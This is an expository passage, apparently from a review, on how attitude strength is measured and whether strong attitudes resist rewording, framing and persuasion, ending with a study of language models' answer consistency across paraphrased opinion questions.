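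The choice of scale also affects the middle-option result. In the 1976 marijuana experiment, people with strong attitudes shifted by 9.5 points and people with weak attitudes by 23.2. In log-odds, these shifts are 0.91 and 1.26. The second is still larger, but the ratio between them is much smaller, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

But the scale cannot explain why strength made no difference on average. The researchers calculated the overall figure of −0.4 in percentage points, a scale that makes strong attitudes look more robust wherever the people who hold them give more lopsided answers.

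### Why strength made so little difference

Krosnick and Schuman considered whether poor measures of strength could explain their results, since a single follow-up question is only moderately reliable and puts some people in the wrong group. They rejected this explanation because poor measurement should produce a weak but fairly consistent pattern, whereas their results pointed in both directions. They added that similar questions had predicted how well attitudes resist persuasion, last over time and guide behavior.

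Their argument about consistency is weaker than it looks. In an experiment the size of the oil survey, a true difference of three points would appear reversed about one time in three. Poor measurement can easily shrink a larger difference to that size. Suppose rewording shifts people with strong attitudes by 6 points and people with weak ones by 18, and the two groups are the same size. If the follow-up question classifies three-quarters of each group correctly, the people labeled strong will shift by 9 points and those labeled weak by 15, so the measured difference will be 6 points instead of 12.

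The researchers also asked whether response effects might come from a few people with extremely weak attitudes, whom their questions were too crude to identify. If so, experiments that isolated a small group with the weakest attitudes should have given clearer results than those that grouped many people together, but they did not.

Another possibility was that response effects are greatest among people who care moderately, because people who care a lot have firm opinions and people who don't care at all barely listen to the details of the question. The researchers could test this only where the follow-up question let them divide people into more than two groups, and they found no reliable sign of it.

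They concluded that response effects probably do not work as they had assumed. For example, if a person agrees with statements out of politeness, a strong opinion about crime may not make them any less likely to agree.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, offer a more detailed account of how this could happen. They divide answering a question into four steps, in which the respondent works out what the question is about, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and chooses an answer. Earlier questions can affect any of these steps. A strong attitude should help with recall and perhaps with judgment, but it is less clear why it would stop someone from misunderstanding the question or wanting to appear consistent.

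Their study of the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress, shows how the first step can go wrong. The bill was favored by 27.5% of respondents when the question came immediately after a block of questions about inflation, compared with 12.5% when it followed questions on unrelated subjects. The inflation questions seem to have led respondents to take the bill for a measure against inflation. When the study was repeated with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared if the wording made clear what the issue was. Strong feelings about inflation would not have prevented this mistake and might have made its effect larger.

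The trade experiment may involve the last step. A person who has just said the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese goods will look unfair if they deny Japan the same right. People with firm views on trade could worry about looking unfair as much as anyone else.

Tourangeau and Rasinski also point out that a stable attitude does not guarantee a stable answer, since an attitude can be accessible either because it is strong or because the previous question brought it up.

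### Studies with fuller measures of strength

Ten years later, Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, returned to the possibility that single questions measure strength badly. They studied context effects, in which earlier questions alter the answers to later ones. In their first experiment, people completed several measures of strength three weeks before the context experiment, so the survey wording could not influence those measures. People with weak attitudes showed significantly larger context effects on one of the two issues.

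A similar pattern appeared in a second experiment, which measured strength by how closely an attitude was connected to the person's other attitudes. In the third, people with weak attitudes again showed larger context effects when the researchers combined several questions about different aspects of strength, but not when they used a single question. Krosnick and Schuman may therefore have been too quick to reject poor measurement as an explanation, at least for question order.

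Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, tested a wider range of response effects. They asked people about their attitudes, measured extremity and response latency, and combined several predictors into overall indices. If Fazio is right that speed reflects a strong association in memory, people who answer quickly might resist rewording even though people who merely say they are certain do not.

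Bassili and Krosnick found that different predictors of attitude strength went with resistance to different response effects. No single property, including response speed, consistently predicted resistance, and the combined indices did no better. They conclude that response effects have several causes and that the predictors of strength do not all measure one underlying quality.

It is not obvious why the combined indices of Lavine and colleagues predicted resistance when theirs did not. Part of the answer may be that Lavine's team looked only at context effects. An attitude with many connections to other attitudes could well be harder to move when earlier questions bring particular considerations to mind, but those connections would help less against a tendency to pick the last answer on a list. Adding several predictors together should make a strength score more precise only if they all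 protect against the same response effect, because if just one of them does, the others dilute it.

### Framing that adds considerations

Framing means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects of it. Some frames are logically equivalent, such as saying that 10% of students fail to graduate or that 90% graduate. Other frames raise different considerations, as when a newspaper describes a rally by an extremist group as an exercise of free speech or as a danger to public order. A reader may reasonably respond to each point. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that carry different information.

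Most of the 27 experiments were closer to equivalent rewording, since changing the order of two answers or replacing "allow" with "forbid" adds no reason to favor either side. The nine counterargument experiments did add a reason, and there too, strong attitudes were no more resistant overall than weak ones. However, a single clause about gun owners' rights is a weak test of how people respond to a full argument.

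Later research has mostly studied frames that emphasize different considerations. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behavior. The effects were small in more realistic experiments where people saw competing frames. These averages include people with both strong and weak attitudes, so we can't tell from them how much strength matters. But they suggest that a person whose answer shifts with one frame will often shift much less after also hearing the other side.

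Slothuus's *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* comes closer to the question of strength. In his experiment, issue frames influenced opinions through different psychological processes, depending on people's political awareness and the strength of their political values. Strong values might therefore change how a frame influences someone without preventing that influence. However, a strong value, such as a commitment to equality, is not the same as a strong attitude toward one policy.

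Sahn, Stoker and Lerman observe that political scientists have written a lot about framing but almost nothing about logically equivalent descriptions of real political problems and their possible solutions. Claims that strong attitudes resist framing therefore rest largely on studies in which the frame may have given people a reason to change their minds.

The claim that strong attitudes resist framing is too broad. It holds best for middle options, at least when effects are measured in percentage points, and it has some support for question order when researchers measure strength with several questions. It may also hold for some frames that add considerations, but the direct evidence is thin. When rewording keeps the meaning, neither certainty nor response speed reliably predicts whose answers will stay the same. A person whose answer changes with the wording may still have a real and strongly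 held opinion.

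## Self-reported strength against measured strength

Krosnick and Schuman judged the strength of attitudes by asking people how strongly they held them. Fazio instead timed how quickly people answered questions about their attitudes. The two methods often pick out different people as having strong attitudes, and psychologists disagree about which to trust.

### Two ways to measure one property

The psychologist John Bassili drew the distinction in 1996. A self-reported measure asks people to describe their own attitude, for example by saying how quickly it came to mind. Bassili called such measures "meta-attitudinal". With an operative measure, the researcher works out the same property from how people produce their answers or from what they retrieve from memory. Researchers can measure several predictors of strength both ways:

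| Property | Self-reported measure | Operative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Ask how quickly the opinion came to mind | Time the answer |
| Ambivalence | Ask how mixed the person's feelings are | Count the good and bad things the person says |
| Knowledge | Ask how much the person knows | Score a quiz |
| Extremity | Ask how extreme the person's view is | Take the distance of the rating from neutral |

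Self-reports require people to know things about their own minds that they may never have noticed. Hardly anyone knows whether they took longer than usual to answer a survey question, so they have to guess. Operative measures avoid this problem. Miller and Peterson add that these measures can detect mental processes people are unaware of, often without extra questions.

But operative measures have faults of their own. To measure ambivalence toward presidential candidates, the political scientist Howard Lavine used a national election survey that asks people what they like and dislike about each candidate. If a person names *P* likes and *N* dislikes, the score is

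ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Someone who names three likes and three dislikes scores 3 − 0 = 3, and someone who names six likes and no dislikes scores 3 − 6 = −3. People don't have to report feeling torn to get a high score. But a talkative person who names five likes and five dislikes scores 5, while a quieter person who names one of each scores only 1, although the second may feel just as torn. A person with nothing to say scores 0 and so looks more ambivalent than someone who names two likes and no dislikes (−1), even though the first person may have a nonattitude rather than mixed feelings.

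### Bassili's comparison

In Bassili's 1996 study, people gave their views on employment quotas, pornography laws and hate speech, and then heard counterarguments. Bassili measured the extremity, ambivalence and accessibility of their attitudes using both self-reports and operative measures. He combined the three operative measures into one index and made a similar index from the self-reports, then compared how well the two indexes predicted resistance to the counterarguments and attitude stability.

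The operative index predicted better, and Bassili concluded that researchers should generally prefer operative measures. He had similarly found in 1993 that how quickly people stated their voting intentions predicted their votes better than how certain they said they were.

Miller and Peterson think Bassili's conclusion is too strong. One reason to agree with them is that some self-reports did well in the same research. Koriat and Adiv (2011) cite Bassili's study as evidence that certainty and speed are among the best predictors of whether attitudes change or stay stable. Conner (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, also cites it for a link between certainty and stability, and notes that researchers often measure certainty with a single question.

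Extremity may also have helped the operative index predict resistance, for a reason that has little to do with insight into the mind. A person who rates quotas at the end of the scale can move a long way toward the other side without crossing the neutral point. If resistance is defined as staying on the same side, extreme ratings will predict it for the same reason that lopsided groups looked robust in the oil survey.

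Resistance and stability also leave out impact, which some self-reports predict well. Political scientists have relied only on self-reports to measure how important people consider an issue. Miller and Peterson describe 2001 research by Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick, which found that people who said an issue was important to them personally were more likely to write to politicians about it, give money to lobbying organizations and attend meetings. People who said it was important for the country were no more likely to do any of these things.

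Earlier studies had found the same difference, but they had usually asked people to name the country's most important problems in their own words and to rate the personal importance of issues from a list, so the difference might have come from the question format. Miller and Krosnick used both formats for both kinds of importance, and personal importance still predicted action while national importance did not. A self-report can therefore predict action well or not at all, depending on exactly what people are asked about.

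### Two measures of one property, or two properties?

If self-reports and direct measures of attitude strength measured the same thing with different accuracy, people who said their opinion came to mind quickly would usually have answered quickly. Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick tested this for knowledge, ambivalence and accessibility. To get a self-report of accessibility, they asked people how long it had taken to think of their opinion, whether it had come to mind quickly or slowly, and how this compared with their opinions on other issues.

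The answers had almost no relation to measured response times. Bassili had found the same for accessibility. Miller and Peterson describe the two kinds of measure as virtually uncorrelated in general, but this is too strong for ambivalence, where both Bassili's and Holbrook and Krosnick's comparisons found a moderate correlation. People seem to have some idea of whether their feelings are mixed, but much less of how fast they answered.

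A low correlation could just mean that one of the measures is mostly noise. If so, the noisy measure should predict very little. Holbrook and Krosnick found instead that the two versions of a property predicted different outcomes, among them how people evaluated candidates, how politically active they were, and whether they sought out information that favored their side. They concluded that the self-reported and operative versions are different properties. Holbrook and Krosnick (2005), in *Meta-psychological vs. operative measures of ambivalence*, accordingly separate perceived conflict from real conflict, and the subtitle of their 2010 chapter on accessibility calls the two versions "two different constructs". (A construct is a psychological property that researchers infer but can't observe directly.)

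People's opinion of their own knowledge can predict whether they speak up about a topic, while their actual knowledge predicts whether a bad argument fools them. For example, a man who believes he knows a great deal about trade policy may argue about it at every family dinner, regardless of how he would score on a quiz. His sister, who would score well but thinks of herself as ignorant, may say nothing and yet see at once what is wrong with a bad argument. An inaccurate self-report can therefore still be useful, as long as researchers do not treat it as a substitute for the quiz.

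### What a factor analysis tests

The same question arises about different predictors, such as importance and certainty. *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength* (Eaton, Majka and Visser, 2008) describes a long dispute between "lumpers", who trace the predictors to one or two underlying properties, and "splitters", who treat each as separate. For years, both sides relied on factor analysis.

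Factor analysis is a way to test whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could account for the correlations among many measures. With one factor *F*, the model for each measure *x* is

*x*ᵢ = λᵢ*F* + *e*ᵢ

Here λᵢ is the measure's loading, or how closely it follows the factor, and *e*ᵢ is everything else that affects it. If all the measures are on a common scale and their *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Two measures with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56.

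Exploratory factor analysis finds the factors that best summarize the correlations among measures, without the researcher specifying those factors in advance. In 1998, Penny Visser applied it to measures of people's attitudes toward capital punishment and abortion. For capital punishment, importance, knowledge and how much people had thought about the issue loaded on one factor, at 0.78, 0.86 and 0.88. Certainty, extremity and the agreement between people's feelings and beliefs loaded on another, at 0.75, 0.83 and 0.76. The results for abortion were similar. Someone who thinks the many measures of attitude strength reflect a few underlying properties would conclude that importance and knowledge are two signs of the same property.

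Visser ran a confirmatory analysis on the same data, specifying the factors in advance and checking whether they could have produced the observed correlations. She measured misfit with the root mean square error of approximation, which is zero for a perfect fit and acceptable up to about 0.06. When she treated importance and knowledge as a single factor, the misfit was 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion. With separate factors, it was 0.03 and 0.06.

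The same data can seem to support both sides. Suppose a survey has two questions about importance and two about knowledge. The two importance questions have a correlation of 0.8, and so do the two knowledge questions, but each importance question has a correlation of only 0.5 with each knowledge question. All four are clearly correlated, so an exploratory analysis may well put them on one factor. But one factor cannot produce these numbers. If it did, the product of the two correlations within pairs would equal the product of any two correlations across pairs that together involve all four questions, because each would equal the product of the four loadings. The first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.25.

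A two-factor model fits exactly if the correlation between the factors is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Importance and knowledge would then be related but share less than half of their variation. Whether to call them one thing or two depends partly on how much overlap a researcher requires.

Krosnick and four colleagues raised another objection to exploratory analyses in 1993. Researchers often measure several predictors on the same rating scale, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which makes the predictors look more closely related than they are. When Krosnick's team corrected for this in confirmatory analyses, very few pairs of predictors had strong correlations and most had none. Models with a single factor consistently fit the data worse than models with separate factors. The objection matters particularly for self-reports, because rating habits can affect all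 of them at once but should have little effect on a response time or a quiz score.

### Causes and consequences

Eaton and colleagues think further factor analyses won't settle the dispute. They propose asking instead whether two predictors have the same causes and effects. If the causes or effects differ, researchers need to keep the predictors separate even when they are highly correlated; otherwise there is little point in separating them, even when the correlation is low.

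Importance and certainty differ by this test. In research that Visser and colleagues published in 2003, people who were certain of their policy views were less likely to find any candidate acceptable other than the one they preferred, while importance made no difference. People high in either were more likely to say they intended to vote, but only importance predicted who actually did. People high in both were especially likely to write to officials or attend public meetings, an effect that neither explained alone. Miller and Peterson add that heavy media coverage of global warming made people see the issue as more important without making them more certain of their views.

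Importance and knowledge, which looked like one factor in Visser's exploratory analysis, also have different causes. In a 2007 study, importance depended on whether a policy affected people's material interests, mattered to those close to them, or involved their core values. Knowledge depended on how closely they followed the news.

People in the same research also received conflicting evidence about the issue. Those who considered the issue important moderated their attitudes less than others, while those who knew more about it moderated theirs somewhat more. The effect of knowledge was weaker and not statistically significant by the usual standard. Still, it suggests that a well-informed attitude may be easier to change when the evidence is mixed, as one would hope is true of beliefs too.

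Certainty and accessibility should be harder to separate, since people might judge how certain they are by how easily an opinion comes to mind. But Eaton and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Ida Berger in which repeated expression made attitudes more accessible but no more certain, while repeated exposure to relevant information made them more certain but no more accessible. Berger also found that people acted more consistently with attitudes they were more certain of, but that greater accessibility made no difference. This last result conflicts with Fazio's experiments and with the meta-analysis by Glasman and Albarracín, so it is not a good reason to give up on accessibility. Berger's study is better evidence that researchers can change one without changing the other.

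In a 2006 review, Visser, George Bizer and Krosnick concluded that no study of this kind had found two predictors with the same causes and entirely the same effects. Findings like these led Eaton and colleagues to call strength an umbrella term. In their view, calling an attitude strong is a bit like calling a person healthy, because neither description helps much in predicting what will happen when one of the conditions behind it changes.

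Some of those conditions lie outside the person. In 2004 experiments, Visser and Robert Mirabile had participants discuss campus issues, such as unannounced dormitory searches, by computer. The experimenters controlled what the other group members appeared to think. Participants whose group seemed divided were more likely to change their minds when they later read a message against their own view. Agreement may have made participants in the other groups more certain, or it may have made changing sides feel socially risky. If changing sides felt risky, a person's attitude could become much easier to change after a move to another city, and earlier measures of certainty or response speed would not have predicted it.

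Researchers are still looking for a single property that explains attitude strength. *Anti-roma Bias (Stereotypes, Prejudice, Behavioral Tendencies)* applies the "connectivity hypothesis" to prejudice against Roma people. Under this hypothesis, an attitude is stronger when its component evaluations are more tightly connected. If one evaluation changes, it conflicts with the others, and the need for consistency pushes them all back toward agreement. This could explain why some attitudes resist change, but it is less clear how it would explain why importance leads people to vote and certainty does not.

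### Using both kinds of measure

Recent literature has moved away from choosing between self-reported and measured strength. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, note that researchers used to classify the predictors of strength as either operative or subjective. They suggest it may be better to recognize that each predictor can have both a structural measure, taken from the attitude's actual makeup, and a subjective one, and that both are useful.

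Certainty is the hardest case for this position. Bassili held that certainty and importance are subjective by nature, and Rucker (2014) states that certainty has no objective measure. Political scientists have still tried to build one. Larry Bartels inferred voters' certainty about a candidate from how often they could place that candidate on policy scales. Michael Alvarez used the average squared distance between a voter's placements of a candidate and the average placement by all respondents, assuming that uncertain voters make larger errors.

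Neither measure tracks certainty exactly. People sometimes say "don't know" to avoid giving an unpopular opinion, and Alvarez's measure would rate a voter who is sure that everyone else has misread a candidate as very uncertain. Both measures also concern beliefs about where a candidate stands, and a voter can be sure of that while having no settled attitude toward the candidate. The two measures show that an operative measure of certainty is possible in principle, but neither is yet a good one for attitudes.

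### What an average can hide

When researchers average several predictors into a single strength score, the irrelevant ones can dilute the useful one considerably. Suppose a researcher puts *k* uncorrelated measures on a common scale and averages them, but only one of them predicts the outcome, with a correlation of *r*. The correlation between the average and the outcome is then

*r*/√*k*

With five measures, if the one useful measure correlates with the outcome at *r* = 0.5, the average correlates with it at about 0.22. The useful measure accounts for 25% of the variance in the outcome, but the average accounts for only 5%. A researcher who looked only at the average could conclude that strength hardly mattered.

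Averaging is a bigger problem when predictors have opposite effects, as importance and knowledge seem to when people read conflicting evidence, because the effects could cancel almost completely. An average also cannot represent combinations of the kind Visser's team found. Someone who is very certain about an issue but considers it trivial can get the same score as someone who is moderate in both certainty and importance, although the two may behave quite differently.

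The right measure therefore depends on what the researcher wants to predict. Someone forecasting turnout should ask how important the issue is to respondents, and someone predicting whether an opinion will survive a counterargument has better reason to measure how quickly respondents answer and how mixed their reactions are. A language model's stated confidence is a self-report, while the share of rewordings under which it keeps its answer is an operative measure. Researchers would need to show that the two are correlated and predict the same things before averaging them.

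## Attitudes that look strong and give way

Even an accurate measure of certainty or extremity can be a poor guide to how durable an attitude is. Psychologists have found that under some conditions people who feel sure of an attitude change it more easily than people with doubts, and that under others enthusiasm collapses faster than mild approval.

### Two kinds of certainty

A student who says "I'm certain I oppose the new exam policy" may mean that she is sure what her attitude is, or that she is sure it is the right one. *Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) calls the first clarity and the second correctness. They often occur together, but someone can be clear that she prefers tea to coffee without thinking that coffee drinkers are mistaken.

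The researchers first used factor analysis to separate clarity from correctness, then showed that they have different causes. Expressing an attitude repeatedly increased clarity. To change correctness, they asked undergraduates for their views on a new university policy, then told them that most other students agreed or that very few did. Students who heard that most others agreed became more certain, above all that their attitude was correct, even though the researchers had assigned the feedback regardless of the students' views.

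In a fourth experiment, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to a message opposing their attitude. Some of this resistance may come from accessibility, which repeated expression also increases. Ida Berger found that repetition made attitudes more accessible but no more certain, perhaps because her certainty questions mostly measured correctness and so missed an increase in clarity.

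Neither manipulation taught the students anything about the policy. Other people's agreement is often some evidence that a view is right, but here it was invented, and repeating an opinion is not evidence for it. A person can therefore become more certain and more resistant to persuasion without any change in their reasons.

People also base their certainty on how well they think they resisted persuasion. In a 2002 experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, participants all argued against the same message, which the experimenters told some of them contained strong arguments and told others contained weak ones. Nobody was persuaded, but people who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain of their original attitudes. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, found a similar effect of about half a standard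 deviation among participants who saw themselves as arguing against the message, but no effect among those who saw themselves as supporting their own position.

Successful resistance can reduce certainty too. In 2007, university students largely rejected a message about a campus policy when they heard that it came from a small minority of students, and then became less sure of their own view. Later experiments traced this loss to students who believed they had rejected the message because of the speaker's minority status and considered that reason illegitimate. A poll that measured only their attitudes would have shown no change, although the students might have been easier to persuade next time.

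DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, argues that the studies usually cited for the claim that certainty produces resistance do not properly test it. The fourth experiment by Petrocelli's team is more direct evidence, but the claim seems to be false for some attitudes.

### When certainty makes an attitude easier to change

Most researchers had assumed that certainty makes any attitude harder to change. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, called this the crystallization hypothesis and proposed an alternative, the amplification hypothesis, in which certainty strengthens whatever tendency an attitude already has. Certainty should therefore make one-sided attitudes, which tend to resist persuasion, more resistant, and make ambivalent attitudes, which tend to give way, even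 easier to change.

Tormala and Clarkson (2009), in *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty*, summarize three experiments on this. In the first, participants read information about a person. For some it was all favorable or all unfavorable, and for others it was mixed, which made them ambivalent. The information came from a source with either high or low credibility, and people who got it from the credible source were more certain of their attitudes. Everyone then read a persuasive message about the same person. The second experiment used the same design with reviews of a new department store. Both gave the following pattern, where each row compares people who were certain with people who were not:

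| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided attitude | Changed more | Changed less |
| Ambivalent attitude | Changed less | Changed more |

Knowing that someone is highly certain does not tell a researcher whether their attitude will resist change, because certainty protected unambivalent attitudes but made ambivalent ones more vulnerable. Giving certainty less weight in a strength score would not solve the problem, since the weight would still have the wrong sign for one of the two kinds of attitude. The weight would have to depend on how ambivalent the attitude is.

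Credibility might have affected something besides certainty, such as how much of the information people accepted. The third experiment avoided this problem by using a separate task to make people feel confident or doubtful. It also measured the impact of attitudes by asking people how likely they were to shop at the store. Certainty made these intentions match one-sided attitudes more closely and ambivalent attitudes less closely.

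A person who trusts mixed information can be easier to persuade than one who doubts it, which is surprising because the doubter has less information to rely on. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol (2020), in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, suggest that certainty makes people rely more on whatever reactions come to mind. If those reactions are mixed, people may confidently reach one verdict today and the opposite one next month. Certainty might also motivate people to look for new information to resolve their mixed feelings.

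In three earlier studies of college students' attitudes toward organic food, alcohol and the presidential candidate Mitt Romney, the same researchers had found that attitudes held with more certainty were more stable when ambivalence was low and less stable when it was high. For a harder test, they used a 1999 telephone survey of Florida voters in which people said twice, about four months apart, whether they were "pro-choice" or "pro-life" on abortion. Of 418 people, 314 gave the same answer both times and 41 switched from one side to the other. The rest moved to or from a neutral answer or "don't know". In the first interview, respondents also rated on five-point scales how much they agreed that their views were "absolutely correct" and that they sometimes had mixed feelings and beliefs about the issue.

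In the researchers' statistical model, one more point of certainty changes the log-odds of giving a different answer the second time by

−0.13 + 0.15 × (*m* − 2.93)

where *m* is the person's rating of how mixed their feelings are and 2.93 is the average rating. For someone whose feelings are fairly one-sided (*m* ≈ 1.3, one standard deviation below average), this comes to −0.37, which multiplies the odds of changing by about 0.69. A person with a 25% chance of changing would then have a 19% chance. The formula reaches zero at *m* = 3.8, and for someone with quite mixed feelings (*m* ≈ 4.6) it gives +0.12, so certainty would make a change slightly more likely.

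But that last figure is well within the margin of error. The voter data therefore confirm only the top row of the table, since certainty went with stability among people with one-sided views but had no detectable effect among the ambivalent. Luttrell and colleagues point out that few people change their minds about abortion and that asking people to choose between categories misses small changes, so the survey may have been unable to detect a reversal. Even without a reversal, the result is a problem for using certainty as a strength score. Certainty clearly mattered for some voters, but it did not reliably predict stability when the researchers left the interaction out of their model.

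The wording of the ambivalence question also mattered. The effect of certainty depended on how mixed people said their views were, but not on how "torn" they said they felt. Someone can accept that both sides have good points without being upset about it, and the mixture of views seems to make the difference.

### Beliefs nobody has had to defend

In the early 1960s, the social psychologist William McGuire studied cultural truisms, his term for beliefs so widely shared that people hardly ever hear anyone dispute them. One was that brushing one's teeth every day is useful. Strictly speaking, this is a belief, not an attitude.

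People often endorsed such truisms in the most extreme terms available, but they were very easily swayed by arguments against them. Tormala and Rucker attribute this to people's lack of experience in defending these beliefs. Most people have probably never needed a reason for brushing their teeth beyond the fact that everybody recommends it. They are like Ruth, who was sure of the pharmacy's opening hours but relied on a single website.

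Before it is attacked, a truism can pass nearly every test of strength that doesn't involve an argument. A person could agree in every survey for forty years that brushing their teeth is useful, and Converse's method would count this as a perfectly stable opinion. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (Rucker, Tormala and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes persistence from resistance in general. Attitudes that last equally well while nobody challenges them may differ greatly in how well they resist a challenge.

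High endorsement and high certainty are evidence that a belief or attitude is durable, because they usually go with durability. But in this case, only an attack on it can show that it is durable.

McGuire's remedy was inoculation. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can build defenses against the real one, and he reasoned that people could prepare for a strong argument by first refuting a weaker one. In a 1961 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave participants a statement of a belief. Some produced reasons for it, while others read arguments against it and refuted them. Two days later, the experimenters attacked the belief. The participants who had refuted objections changed their minds less than those who had produced supporting reasons.

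Thinking of reasons for a belief protected it less than reading reasons against it. Someone who has listed three benefits of brushing still has no reply to the claim that it wears away enamel. Refuting objections gives a person practice at replying and warns them that the belief is open to dispute. It might also make them more certain, as in the experiments with labeled messages, though certainty had no role in McGuire's theory.

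Someone could use inoculation to protect a false belief, and a person who has practiced dismissing objections may dismiss a good one. To tell a well-founded belief from one that is merely durable, a researcher would need to test whether people respond differently to good and bad arguments.

### Enthusiasm after a hard choice

People who choose between two similarly attractive options tend to like the one they chose more afterwards. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has turned down a good camera can reduce this discomfort by dwelling on what is good about the one they bought. People do this most when they are highly involved in the choice, so one might expect the resulting attitude to last.

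In three experiments reported in *Fragile Enhancement of Attitudes and Intentions Following Difficult Decisions* (Litt and Tormala, 2010), participants made an easy or a difficult choice between products, rated the product they had chosen, and then read a negative customer review. Difficult choices led to more extreme initial ratings but also to greater vulnerability to the review. Greater involvement in the choice strengthened this pattern. In *Consumer remorse* (2010), a University of Chicago press release about the research, Litt and Tormala call such attitudes "fragile and bubble-like" and warn that building up a difficult choice may make buyers happier at first but more dissatisfied later.

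Greater vulnerability can mean two things. Suppose the easy choosers rate their product 7 out of 10 and the difficult choosers rate theirs 8. If the review brings both groups down to 6, the difficult choosers have lost twice as much, but only because they also lost the extra liking that came from justifying the choice. This would show that the extra liking was fragile, but not that the attitude as a whole was weaker. It would be weaker if the difficult choosers dropped to 5 while the easy choosers dropped to 6, because the difficult choice would then have left them with a worse opinion than an easy one would have.

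The source of an extreme attitude may therefore matter as much as its extremity. A shopper can give a camera the highest rating after using it for years, or after trying to stop thinking about the one they didn't buy. Tormala and Rucker still regard extremity as a predictor of strength, because most of the evidence supports this. In John Bassili's 1996 study, for example, people with more extreme attitudes changed them less when they heard counterarguments.

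### Arguments that work better on strong attitudes

In *Attitude Strength*, Petty, Siev and Briñol review recent evidence that some persuasion techniques may work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones. Researchers had long assumed that practically every technique would work better on weak attitudes.

This could happen through matching, in which a message appeals to whatever an attitude is based on. In a 1999 experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, Leandre Fabrigar and Petty invented a sea animal called the lemphur. Some participants learned favorable facts about it, such as its benefits to the local economy, and others read a description meant to arouse warm feelings. The experimenters then tried to turn everyone against the animal. An encyclopedia entry with negative information worked better on people whose liking came from facts, and a gruesome account of a lemphur attack on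 a person worked better on those whose liking came from feelings.

Matching also affects moral attitudes, although these are generally harder to change. In a 2019 study by Andrew Luttrell and colleagues, people with moral reasons for their views on recycling were more persuaded by a message about moral harm than by one about cost and feasibility. People with practical reasons showed the reverse pattern.

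This result shows that moral attitudes have a weak point, which is slightly different from what Petty, Siev and Briñol claim. Showing that a technique works better on strong attitudes requires testing it on both strong and weak ones and finding a larger change in the strong ones. Comparing two messages aimed at the same strong attitude does not show this. The practical possibilities have attracted attention anyway, and *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits* (Briñol, Burton and colleagues, 2025) discusses tailoring messages to the recipient's strongest traits.

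How well a test measures an attitude's durability therefore depends on which attacks it uses. Researchers who had tried only arguments about cost would have judged the moral attitudes toward recycling more durable than they were.

### Weak attitudes behind extreme actions

Attitudes that seem weak can also have impact, the other half of the definition of strength. People with ambivalent political attitudes are less likely to vote, as expected if ambivalence is a sign of weakness. But Siev and Petty (2024), in *Ambivalent attitudes promote support for extreme political actions*, found that they are also more willing to support extreme actions on behalf of their own side.

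Their six studies included 13,055 people. In two national surveys of Americans, those who were more ambivalent about the political parties were less likely to say they would vote but slightly more likely to support partisan violence. The link with support for violence held for all four questions in one survey and three of the four in the other. The effects were small but mostly remained when the researchers accounted for political interest, ideology and a tendency to choose answers near the middle of the scale. The researchers then combined 19 of their own samples, in which people had said how willing they were to do things ranging from displaying their views in public to fighting opponents or sacrificing their lives. Ambivalence usually makes people less willing to act, but the more extreme the action, the more this effect reversed.

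Most of these measures record what people say they would do rather than actual violence. One study came closer to measuring behavior by asking 250 participants to commit possible raffle winnings to environmental organizations known for extreme tactics, and it found the same pattern.

Siev and Petty think that mixed feelings about an important issue are uncomfortable and that extreme action is attractive because it signals commitment. People might be trying to get rid of their ambivalence, or they might accept it and compensate by trying to look more decisive than they feel. The researchers led some participants to think that ambivalence about the issue was justified and others to think that it was not. Ambivalence made extreme action more attractive in the first group, and this effect was suppressed in the second. That fits compensation better, because if people wanted to get rid of their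 ambivalence, hearing that it was justified should have weakened the effect. An observer who judged strength by how far someone would go for a cause could easily mistake such a person for someone with no doubts.

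## Language models asked the same question in different words

Rewording a question tests the robustness of an answer without the complications of argument. This is easier with a language model than with a person, who may remember an earlier version. A researcher can ask a model fifty versions in separate conversations and see which wordings change the answer.

### Paraphrased questions

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B. They had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", at a temperature of zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's word choice.

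On average, about 90% of the paraphrases of a question got that question's most common answer from DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude. The other two models were somewhat less consistent. But a model that says "Yes" to everything would score 100% on this measure, so Alhetelah and Ahmad also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the answer to a paraphrase matches the answer to the original question, and *p*ₑ is how often they would match if the model gave its answers at random in the same proportions. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.67 for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 and GPT-3.5.

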